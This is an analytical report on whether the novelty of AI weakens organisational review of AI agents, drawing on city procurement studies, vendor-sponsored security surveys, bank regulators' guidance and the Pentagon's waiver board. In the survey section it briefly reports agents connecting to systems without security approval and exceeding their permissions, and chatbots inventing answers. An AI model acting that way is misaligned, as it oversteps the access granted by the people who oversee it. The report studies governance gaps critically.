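This suggests an indirect way for novelty to weaken review. A city might run only a small trial of the invoice tool because agents are new, and the small scale would put the purchase below the threshold. By contrast, it might buy an email connector for every department at once and give it a full review. The trial could still be the more careful choice, since the US cities normally had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's system, and some used short-term contracts to try AI before committing.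 The danger is greatest if a city later expands the trial without doing the review it missed.

An agency can also buy AI without planning to. One agency bought a case management system to help welfare caseworkers evaluate claims. The system used AI to choose the order in which caseworkers saw the claims, which could affect the outcome. Because the agency had not considered AI when it planned the purchase, it never triggered the AI checks, and the process had no later stage for returning to them.

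The remaining loophole is to build the system in house, since an agency that buys nothing never goes through procurement. A government attorney told Zick and colleagues that this was a significant obstacle in Brazil, where government bodies develop most of their own AI. An agent that staff assemble from software they already have could also escape review, unless someone treats it as a production change.

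Some agencies missed the checks simply because they did not know the checklists existed. Where the rules covered only high-risk systems, departments often could not tell whether their systems qualified. One official said this was the question the office received most often. Agencies also supplied the information that determined their own systems' risk level, which gave them a reason to make a system sound harmless. An agency that wanted to avoid the checklist would therefore do better to play down a product's novelty than to advertise it.

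Zick and colleagues give examples of these loopholes but don't estimate how often agencies use them. The examples show that agencies can avoid checks designed specifically for AI, but not that they avoid ordinary checks more often for AI than for other software.

### Reviewers who don't know what to ask

A purchase can also pass through every step and still get a weak review. Participants told Johnson and colleagues that sales representatives strongly influenced what cities knew about AI, partly through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. Vendors tended to provide basic information only when asked. When one city bought a chatbot service, its team did not consider that the chatbot might invent answers, and a participant said that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

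Even an honest demonstration would be a poor test of a chatbot. A chatbot that answers one question in 20 wrongly has about a 60% chance of answering ten randomly chosen questions without a mistake, and a vendor that chooses the questions can improve those odds. A demonstration is a better test of a conventional program, which will usually repeat a calculation correctly once it has done it correctly.

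The standard software review had the same gap as the chatbot's weak review, so hype may not explain the gap. Reviewers typically asked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They rarely asked whether its answers were right, because they assumed the programmers had made it work as intended. Four of the seven cities still assessed AI much like other software, so a reviewer there could have asked the chatbot vendor every usual question without asking whether the chatbot's answers were right.

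The chatbot's review did not suit it, but by the test of the invoice example, it may have been no weaker than the review ordinary software would have received. The most likely cause of the poor fit is that the technology really was new and expertise was lacking. One IT specialist with more than 15 years' experience worried that she could not protect her city from risks she did not understand. The demonstrations may also have made buyers less inclined to look for faults, as the experiments on perceived risk and benefit would suggest, but the interviews can't separate that effect from ignorance.

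Buyers need to know how to interpret vendors' answers as well as what to ask. A privacy specialist said that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what counted as good. Zick and colleagues describe a subtler problem. A tool that predicts reoffending might make mistakes equally often for Black and white people, but err by rating Black people as high-risk and white people as low-risk. A buyer who compared only the overall error rates would conclude that the tool was fair.

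Zick and colleagues also had a Harvard research lab look for ways to satisfy the World Economic Forum's guidelines while defeating their purpose. Most involved a vendor interpreting a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could avoid explaining its algorithm by claiming that it was too complex, and a buyer without expertise might not know that a simpler model could work equally well. Disclosure forms have a similar weakness. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that vendors often treat them as marketing.

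### Evidence on cause

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. They did not count purchases, so the interviews can't establish how often this happens. Even if they are right, cities may buy ordinary software the same way. In the earlier version of the study, a participant with years of experience in IT procurement said that the vast majority of the department's software purchases were below the price threshold and never went to a formal solicitation. A chief data officer described subscribing to "a mountain of stuff on our credit cards". Cities adopted these purchasing rules long before the current interest in AI, and the rules exempt any purchase below the threshold from formal solicitation.

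Participants mostly said that employees chose the shorter routes to save time. One employee had already decided which vendor was the "best partner" and did not want to spend months on a solicitation. That employee would probably have felt the same when buying something other than AI.

The clearest sign of novelty's appeal comes from a senior IT manager, who thought most departments' attitude was "I want to buy the cool thing". This manager also mentioned the wish to improve operations and to get promoted, and said the promise of efficiency outweighed concerns about inaccuracy. This is one reviewer's impression of colleagues, and it mixes novelty with usefulness and career ambition. Still, it shows how wanting new technology could make departments impatient with review. Other IT leaders said some departments saw them as a bureaucratic hurdle.

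Three cities in the study had added checks for AI to their standard purchasing process, and the other four had left it unchanged, which is some evidence against the idea that novelty weakens review. However, the researchers recruited participants partly through contacts who were already interested in AI governance, and the sample leaned towards large cities. Both probably made extra scrutiny look more common than it was. Participants were also describing procedures, which busy reviewers may not follow closely.

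A more recent audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) shows similar shortcuts. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies in detail and analysed 44 related contracts and agreements, some of them defence agreements outside the usual purchasing regulations. One agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had never asked for. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract because they could not award a new one in time to meet their deadlines. This limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

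The emergency agency faced a deadline, which could have forced the same choice for any software. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave a reason more closely tied to novelty. They said that some contracts took two years to award and that, at that pace, agencies were no longer buying innovation. Their complaint has some basis in the technology, because a two-year wait matters more for a product that is changing quickly than for a mature payroll system. But a manager could use the same kind of argument to get a slow security assessment waived.

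Fast change in the AI market made another official more cautious. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, compared it to the search engine market of the early 2000s. The official warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista, a search engine that Google overtook.

GAO did not examine comparable purchases of ordinary software, so its audit can't show whether agencies take these shortcuts more often for AI. Cities that require a ticket for all software may already have the records for a better test. A researcher could match AI requests with ordinary ones of similar price and data access, then compare the questions reviewers asked and the conditions they set. The records would still omit anyone who never opened a ticket.

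## Surveys of how companies approve AI agents

Surveys cover far more organizations than the interviews with city employees did, and several in 2026 included questions specifically about AI agents. Most respondents work in IT or security, so their answers reflect what they know or believe about their employers, which may differ from what the employers do.

### The 14.4% figure

In February 2026, the software company Gravitee published a report on the security of AI agents. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, the report found that only 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval.

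*85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (Dumbris, 2026) is an article promoting a product that controls agents' connections. It first treats 14.4% as the share of agents with complete approval, but then as the share of organizations with complete approval for all their agents.

These are very different claims. If every firm has the same number of agents and 14.4% of firms approve all of theirs, the overall share of approved agents still depends on how many the other firms approve.

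| Share of their agents that the other firms approve | Share of all agents with approval |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Half | 57% |
| Nine in ten | 91% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

The third row, for example, is 0.144 + (0.856 × 0.9) = 0.914. The same survey result is therefore consistent with companies approving almost nothing or almost everything.

The second reading also puts companies with many agents at a disadvantage. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of full approval, the chance that all of them are approved is 77% at a firm with five agents but only 14% at a firm with 38. Large companies would probably do badly by this standard for ordinary software too, since few could vouch for every program on every computer.

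Gravitee's 14.4% seems more likely to be the share of respondents who said all their company's agents have approval than the share of all agents that have it. Respondents can easily say whether all their agents have approval, whereas working out a share of all agents would require every respondent to count them. Dumbris paraphrases the question as asking what fraction of an organization's agents had complete approval, but the 14.4% could then be either the average answer or the share of respondents who answered "all". Without Gravitee's exact question and answer options, we can't tell which it is or conclude from the figure that most agents lack approval.

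The 85.6% of agents that Shadow AI Watch lists as lacking full approval include those with partial approval. For example, an invoice tool might count as partly approved if the security team had tested it but the IT department had not yet signed the form, even though the security test is the more important check.

Secondary reports also differ on who took part. Claw Times gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners. Shadow AI Watch describes a separate survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in the US and UK, which supplied the executives' answers. These accounts don't make clear which group answered the question about approval. Secondary reports also disagree about another of Gravitee's findings. Shadow AI Watch reports that 88% of organizations had "confirmed or suspected" security incidents involving agents, while Dumbris calls the incidents "reportable",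 which suggests they were much more serious.

Nine months before the report, Gravitee's chief executive said companies were anxious to adopt agents but "being cautious too, particularly around governance and control" (BetaNews, *Governance is top priority for agentic AI users*, 2025). Both accounts could be accurate, because a cautious company can still have one agent that nobody approved.

### Agents that security teams had not known about

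An agent that nobody knows about can't have passed a security review, so surveys of such agents are more direct evidence of skipped review. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes secure cloud computing, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for its report *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

In the survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The title suggests that most companies have agents they still don't know about, but a company that discovers a hidden agent may shut it down or review it the same week.

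Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The company's own account, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), is more specific and describes respondents discovering at least one "AI agent or autonomous workflow" that someone had created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams.

An "autonomous workflow" might be a script that copies files every night, which employees were writing long before AI agents existed. The hidden agents emerged most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language model platforms (47%). Some of the 82% may therefore be ordinary shadow IT that is now called an AI agent.

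The alliance contrasts the 82% who found hidden agents with the 68% who were highly confident that they could see their agents. The two figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must be in both groups. These answers can be consistent, because a security team that searches regularly will probably find hidden agents and also feel confident about finding the next one. A team that never searches will find none and would be counted in the other 18%, so that figure is less reassuring than it appears.

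The 82% figure is hard to reconcile with the CSIRO interviews, in which participants from 27 Australian infrastructure operators reported no shadow agents. Chance is an implausible explanation, because if 82% of such operators had discovered one and were willing to mention it, the probability of interviewing 27 operators without hearing of any would be close to zero. The dates don't explain the gap either, since the interviews continued for about three months after the survey.

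The samples and definitions explain more of the difference. The alliance surveyed IT and security professionals at organizations of various sizes and locations, and these professionals are likely to come across hidden software. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed mainly senior leaders and acknowledge that they may have missed local practices among frontline staff. A survey respondent could count a nightly script as an autonomous workflow, but an executive would be unlikely to mention one in an interview about unapproved AI.

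Sponsorship may also have affected the results, because Token Security benefits if hidden agents seem common, while CSIRO doesn't sell a product for finding them. The survey probably overstates how many companies have hidden agents that run on a language model, and the interviews probably understate it.

### Access and the power to refuse

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey in which 202 IT and security leaders described how their organizations give agents access. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted the survey for Cequence, a security company.

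| How agents get access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Only the access the task needs | 32.7% |
| Broad access, with periodic review | 38.1% |
| Broad access, with little or no review | 7.9% |
| Every permission held by the person who deployed the agent | Nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | Almost 9% |

Under the fourth arrangement, the invoice tool could release payments if a finance director with that power set it up, even though its task is only to enter them. Yet 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. At least six in ten respondents therefore expressed this confidence while describing an arrangement looser than least privilege.

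This is good evidence of a gap between belief and practice, but the gap may not be specific to agents.

In the same survey, 67.8% of respondents said a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped an agent deployment. Organizations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and security concerns were the leading reason, at 48.5%. In its report, Cequence treats the delays as a sign that governance comes too late. That may be true in some cases, but a reviewer who stops a deployment because the agent can read every mailbox is doing the job properly.

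Security chiefs had the authority to approve deployments in only 15.8% of the organizations, while chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of deployments. A chief information officer may still consult the security team before approving a deployment, but the person deciding is often also responsible for delivering new technology and might find it easier to overrule an objection.

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed a larger sample but asked a less specific question. Its survey covered 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs. Of these, 21% said their organization had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature capabilities include clear limits on what an agent can decide alone, real-time monitoring and complete records of an agent's actions.

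A company could review every agent thoroughly before launch and still be in Deloitte's 80% because it has no real-time monitoring. So could a company that has only one small pilot and sees no need yet for a full governance model. The figure reflects how developed companies' governance is, and is weak evidence of how many skip, waive or cut back reviews.

### Results from October and November 2026

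The newest surveys focus more on what happens after agents are running. In the October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reports, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. This is close to an admission of weak review, but the statement covers AI tools in general and doesn't define "right". A company could honestly agree if it did its usual security assessment and then learned about prompt injection a month later.

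About a quarter of respondents said an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Zorz describes these cases as agents going where they weren't supposed to, so some of the agents may have passed a review before launch and later exceeded their permissions. That would be a failure to enforce limits, which is different from an employee skipping review by connecting an agent without asking.

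About a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that it's hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. According to Nandakumara, organizations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

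Real newness could plausibly weaken review in this way. If the accounts department can't predict which supplier folders the invoice tool will need, it may grant access to all of them for a trial and never narrow it, which resembles a waiver with no end date. Calling the tool an "email connector" wouldn't help, because the department still wouldn't know which folders it needed. However, this explanation comes from one vendor, Illumio, which has an interest in access controls.

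In October, Cisco published another survey, of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% said their organization had not clearly defined who owns AI monitoring. Unclear ownership would make it harder to notice that an approved agent had changed, but the finding doesn't show how organizations approve agents.

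The November survey reported by Pogorelec gives some evidence that companies value control over speed. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% put deploying AI as quickly as possible among theirs. Security, governance and compliance was also the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%.

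Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems. Pogorelec gives no equivalent figure for companies that moved slowly, so speed may not have caused the problems.

The software company Jitterbit found a similar preference for caution in a survey summarized in *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*. When evaluating new tools, 47% of respondents considered AI accountability, which Jitterbit defines as security, auditability and guardrails, the most important factor. The figure rose to two-thirds among organizations that made the most advanced use of agents, whereas one would expect it to fall if enthusiasm for agents made buyers careless. But people often name safety as their priority in a survey and might still approve the tool with the better demonstration.

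### Who pays for the questions

Gravitee, Token Security, Cequence and Cisco sell products for managing or securing companies' technology. Another agent security company, Zenity, paid for an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 professionals in late 2025 and helped write its questions. The alliance's own analysts handled the data in both of its surveys. A sponsor can influence which questions people answer and which result goes in the headline, though sponsorship doesn't make the answers false.

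These surveys, like the surveys of employees, almost never include the same questions about ordinary software. A company that sells security for agents has little reason to pay for that comparison, because it might find that agents are no worse.

These sponsors also use novelty framing to argue for more scrutiny. Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, said in the alliance's press release that agents are "a new type of identity and legacy controls don't work". Believing this should lead buyers to add checks, but it could also lead them to neglect useful old ones, such as asking whether an invoice tool needs access to every mailbox.

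### Checks before deployment have become more common

The best evidence of change over time comes from two World Economic Forum surveys that asked whether organizations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. The share of respondents who said yes rose from 37% in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) to 64% in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026).

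The first survey had 321 qualified respondents and ran in September and October 2024. The second had 804 and ran from late August to 1 October 2025. Neither group was a random sample, and different people may have answered each year, so a change in who took part could account for some of the 27-point rise. With random samples of these sizes, the rise would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

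A shift towards larger organizations couldn't account for all of the increase. In the first survey, 31% of small organizations, 46% of medium-sized ones and 59% of large ones had a process. At those rates, the overall figure in the second survey would have been only 59% even if every respondent had worked for a large organization.

The answer options also changed. In the second survey, 40% said they reviewed AI tools periodically, 24% reviewed them once, 29% had no process and 7% didn't know. Offering two kinds of "yes" may have encouraged a few more people to choose one, but it seems unlikely to have changed the answers of a quarter of respondents.

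The share of organizations with a check rose in the same year that interest in agents grew, which counts against the idea that excitement about AI steadily weakens review. Awareness of danger may partly explain the rise, since 87% of respondents to the second survey thought AI vulnerabilities had increased.

The figures could still fit a more limited claim, that review was weak when generative AI first spread through companies and then caught up. By autumn 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, most respondents still had no process for checking AI tools. Excitement could have caused the delay, but so could the time it normally takes to write a new procedure. The survey question also covers all AI tools, so the invoice tool and a program that transcribes meetings would count equally. A company can also have a process that its employees ignore.

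The second survey comes closest to comparing AI with ordinary technology. In it, 66% of organizations said they evaluated their suppliers' security, and 65% involved security staff in procurement, almost the same as the 64% that had a check for AI tools. If the questions were equivalent, this would suggest that organizations check AI about as often as their other purchases.

The two questions aren't quite equivalent. Respondents picked supplier checks from a list of possible measures, while the AI question asked directly about one process. People tend to report more when asked directly, so the 64% for AI may be slightly too high. A supplier check also covers the company selling a product and could miss the product's own permissions. Still, the World Economic Forum figures don't show a large gap between checks on AI and checks on ordinary purchases.

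### Fear of falling behind

Executives report pressure to adopt technology quickly, as the bandwagon theories would predict. IBM (2025) worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value.

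The question was about value, though, not the potential harm that a security review assesses. A chief executive can pay for the invoice tool without knowing whether it will save money, and still let the security team deny it access to payments. The question also covered "some technologies", which might include a new data center as well as AI.

Only 37% of the chief executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, so at least 27% felt the pressure to invest but didn't endorse speed at the expense of accuracy. Most (65%) also said their organizations were choosing uses of AI based on evidence of returns. They had reason to be careful, as they reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return in recent years.

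IBM sells AI and consulting, and its report adds to the pressure it measures. In the foreword, IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who weren't using AI and their own data to move forward were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". A board member who read that might well question a security team's request for another month to review an AI agent.

The November survey reported by Pogorelec comes closer to linking this pressure with review. 87% of respondents said AI initiatives needed faster authorization to stay competitive. Of those, 91% also said their organizations needed more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. Faster approval need not weaken review if it leaves reviewers more time for the riskier tools, but managers under pressure could also speed up approval by dropping the questions that take longest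 to answer.

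## Official rules that exempt or speed up AI because it is new

Surveys rarely show why an organization reviewed an AI agent lightly. Official rules can be more informative, because officials who loosen a rule usually give their reasons. They may argue that AI is too new or changes too fast for the existing rule (novelty), or that waiting would do too much harm (urgency). Officials can also cite urgency to waive a rule for something old, such as a bridge repair. The two arguments overlap when officials think delay is harmful because the technology is transformative.

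### Bank guidance that leaves out AI agents

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced the model risk management guidance that banks had used since 2011. In the OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI models from the new guidance because the models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They are unusually explicit about this reason, and they don't argue that banks need to adopt AI urgently.

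The law firm Orrick compared the old guidance with the new in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance, for the models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Who validates | Detailed advice on separate reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | The rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
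| How to validate | Specific procedures, such as checking computer code and analysing cases where staff overrode the model | The same broad components, with much less detail |
| Management | Detailed duties for the board and auditors, and a yearly policy review | Clear roles, accountability and effective policies |

The regulators therefore asked less of banks for ordinary credit models too. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments had suggested that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially for small banks. That complaint is unrelated to novelty, so novelty can explain only why the regulators went further and left AI agents out altogether.

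The new guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, such as credit models. A bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The exclusion therefore removed a written benchmark for agents rather than a binding rule. That benchmark can still matter inside a bank, because a validator who wants another month to test the invoice tool has a stronger case if regulators have described the tests they consider sound.

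Banks still have to manage the risks of an excluded tool. In a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the regulators tell banks to use their general risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything not covered. A bank would need to decide which mailboxes the invoice tool can read and who can release a payment, but the regulators no longer offer specific advice on how to validate the tool.

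Whether the manager calls the invoice tool a "frontier AI agent" or an "email connector" should make no difference here, because the tool contains a language model and so falls outside the guidance. The regulators also exclude simple rule-based software, so the guidance wouldn't cover a real email connector that followed fixed rules either. The exclusion of language models matters more when a bank uses one to replace a model that the guidance covers. If a bank switches from a statistical model to a language model to rate loan applicants, its choice of the newer technology takes the rating model outside the guidance, although lending law still applies.

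The guidance makes a separate exception for urgency for the models it covers. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the regulators accept that "an urgent business need" may require them to use it sooner. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This conditional exception applies to routine forecasting models as much as to novel ones.

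### Whether novelty removed a standard

Critics can fairly say that agents lost a specific standard because they were treated as new. The 2011 guidance did not exclude generative or agentic AI, and it defined models more broadly. It's less certain that a bank would have treated the invoice tool as a model, since the tool reads emails and takes actions, while model risk management was designed around numerical estimates. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially those about agents.

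The defence of the exclusion is that detailed guidance would soon have been out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the challenge of adapting faster than anyone can write rules, but says banks still have to act. The risk of outdated guidance is real, since the previous guidance stayed in place for 15 years, and a bank that followed an obsolete test might feel safer than it was.

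This defence works better for detailed procedures than for broad principles, but the new guidance consists mostly of principles, such as having someone independent and competent challenge the model, and understanding its limitations before relying on it. These would suit an AI agent reasonably well, so the regulators could have applied them to agents and left the testing methods for later.

Not everyone in the industry wanted an exclusion either. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for retail banks, told the White House's science office that the principles in the existing guidance should apply to banks' adoption of AI. It asked for clarification and modest improvements instead of an overhaul.

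In April, the regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA still described the request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the regulators have issued it since, and the longer they take, the more this temporary gap looks like a lasting exemption.

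Bank supervisors seem to have been paying more attention to AI. Quartz (2026) reported in June on regulators' scrutiny of AI in routine bank examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter in reporting that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for ensuring that these systems operate safely. But attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

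The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners to assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for AI (OCC, 2026). It designed the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems. The OCC again called the technology novel and rapidly evolving, but this time concluded that it should update the framework regularly. It was therefore able to write guidance despite the rapid change, although it had more than six extra months to prepare this document.

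The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It suggests ranking each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. By the OCC's reasoning, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. An invoice tool that can release payments would therefore rank high even if its manager called it an email connector.

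This is a sensible way to make labels matter less, but the framework has limited force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and didn't intend it to create new requirements. It also comes from only one of the three regulators.

### The Pentagon's waiver board

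The US defense department, now called the Department of War, has gone much further than the bank regulators, mainly on grounds of urgency. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) set up seven priority projects. One develops agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another deploys agents in office work.

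Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, and it can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate include those in contracting, in testing and certification, and in authorizations to operate, which are formal decisions that a system is secure enough to run on a military network. These three areas correspond to the purchasing, validation and security checks that an invoice tool would face in a company.

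Hegseth also made it harder to refuse requests for data. An office that denies a request from the department's chief digital and AI office must justify the denial to the under secretary within seven days. The under secretary can then resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. Ordinary least privilege requires the person who wants access to justify it, so requiring a justification from the person who refuses could easily encourage busy officials to say yes.

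The strategy also requires the AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. This rule is close to novelty framing, because it favours a model for being recent, whether or not it does the job better. Each replacement changes a system already in use, so the department would need to do more reviews while spending less time on each one.

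Most of Hegseth's reasoning, however, is about urgency. He describes military AI as a race, tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "imperfect alignment", but it probably includes AI systems that don't quite do what their users intend. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as testing and authorization as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

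Novelty supports this argument in two ways. Hegseth calls the existing barriers "vestiges of legacy information technology", implying that they are obsolete. He also expects AI to redefine military affairs, which makes delay seem dangerous. A general who urgently needed more artillery shells could make the same wartime argument, but could hardly claim that the rules for testing shells were meant for an earlier technology.

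Whether slowness is the greater risk depends on what the system does. Suppose a three-month review delays a tool that would save $50,000 a month, so the delay costs $150,000. If the review cuts the chance of a $1 million loss from 10% to 5%, it is worth only $50,000. If the possible loss is $20 million, it is worth $1 million. Hegseth's strategy applies the same claim to software that drafts memos and agents that help choose targets, though he could be right about the first and wrong about the second.

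### The case for speed and the case against it

Some of the delays are hard to defend. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper for a defense acquisition symposium, US Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney reports that the army, navy and air force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize a system. He adds that after one service certifies a model, another may repeat the whole evaluation without even having to read the first one. To meet the 30-day target, the services would have to cut the usual time by at least two-thirds.

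Removing this kind of duplicate work need not weaken review. The strategy calls for services to accept each other's authorizations more quickly, which would save time without skipping the original check. The risk is that a review of one setup may not cover a different use, as when cities join another government's contract. Courtney notes that authorization for the army's office network doesn't automatically extend to devices in the field. Someone in a hurry might dismiss a second check as duplication, even though those devices may be disconnected from the network and work in quite different conditions.

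Courtney cites a department manual that requires the government to test AI on data independent of the contractor's training data. Without that requirement, a model could score well by recognizing examples from its training data. The requirement appears to be the department's own policy, so the board could presumably waive it unless a statute also imposes it.

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University, argues that the strategy wrongly presents speed and governance as a straight trade-off. It warns that the department has turned governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". It also criticizes Hegseth's order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", because the order shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government. The department would then need more people who can judge risk, just as retirements, buyouts and job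 cuts are shrinking its purchasing workforce.

The point about staff is the most persuasive, because the board can waive a check before anyone has time to work out what it would have found. The charge that the department sees only a trade-off is slightly too strong, because Hegseth asks for agent deployment that is "rapid and secure" and adds a new check, benchmarks for models' objectivity. But as the commentary points out, contracting officers have no method for judging whether a model is objective. Adding a vague test while threatening well-established ones could still weaken the review overall.

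The board's design is also a concern. Hegseth's strategy doesn't require waivers to have an end date, a public record or safeguards to replace the missing check. The board answers to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives the monthly progress reports on the priority projects. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An official with that goal may not be the best person to decide when a slow test is worth waiting for.

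Congress had already set some limits in a defense law that the president signed on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued the strategy. According to Courtney, the law gave the department 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance that covers threats such as prompt injection. It also required a security framework that extends the department's existing ones, and a team to develop standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models.

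The board can't waive these duties because they come from a statute, but it might be able to waive parts of the policies the department writes to fulfil them. For example, if Congress requires the department to have testing standards, and the department decides that each agent must pass a two-week attack exercise, the exercise may count as a non-statutory requirement, which the board could waive. The protection Congress provides depends partly on how specific the law is.

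It is unclear whether the board has granted any waivers. The strategy shows that the department's leaders want officials to challenge review requirements, but not that the department has deployed any agent without a test it would otherwise have required. Courtney describes the board as reactive, dealing with obstacles one at a time, and proposes a permanent certification process with different levels of assurance. Such a process would be easier to audit than a series of exceptions, and program managers would know in advance which tests to prepare for.

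### Priority in federal cloud authorization

FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for US government use, shows that officials can speed up the review of a new technology without necessarily lowering the standard. In June 2024, the program began giving priority to certain "emerging" technologies, starting with generative AI. The program expected to prioritize up to 12 AI services at first, according to *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) from GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP. These services would go through the normal authorization process but start sooner.

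In an earlier draft of the scheme, FedRAMP said the authorization itself would take about as long as for similar products. The "emerging" label therefore changed a product's place in the queue but, at least on paper, did not change how it was assessed.

FedRAMP relaxed one requirement for getting priority. It dropped a plan to evaluate AI services against set benchmarks and instead asked vendors for model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's purpose and limitations. A vendor's own description is weaker evidence than a test, but the change affected only which products could move up the queue. FedRAMP also barred services with priority from using government data for general AI training unless the customer opted in.

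A second scheme took effect on 18 August 2025, six days after a council of federal chief information officers "urgently requested" it (GSA, 2025). It covered conversational AI for "routine and repeated use by federal workers", and "routine" is almost the opposite of a novelty label. The 2024 scheme had made newness a condition of priority, but the council based its 2025 request on urgency and demand.

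To qualify, a service needed evidence of demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council. It also had to keep customers' data separate, offer features such as role-based access control, and be able to meet FedRAMP's requirements within two months. FedRAMP (2025) let these vendors apply outside the usual submission window and gave them extra help, but they still had to meet all the initial submission requirements of the 20x Phase One pilot. The first service on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise, for which OpenAI was seeking a "Low" authorization, the level for systems where a security failure would do limited harm.

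The 2025 scheme therefore gave AI vendors more than earlier review, but nothing in it shows that FedRAMP accepted weaker security from them. Approvals on the breakthrough drug track, by contrast, were often based on smaller trials. FedRAMP was also developing 20x for cloud services in general, so any difference between 20x and its older process would not be special treatment for AI.

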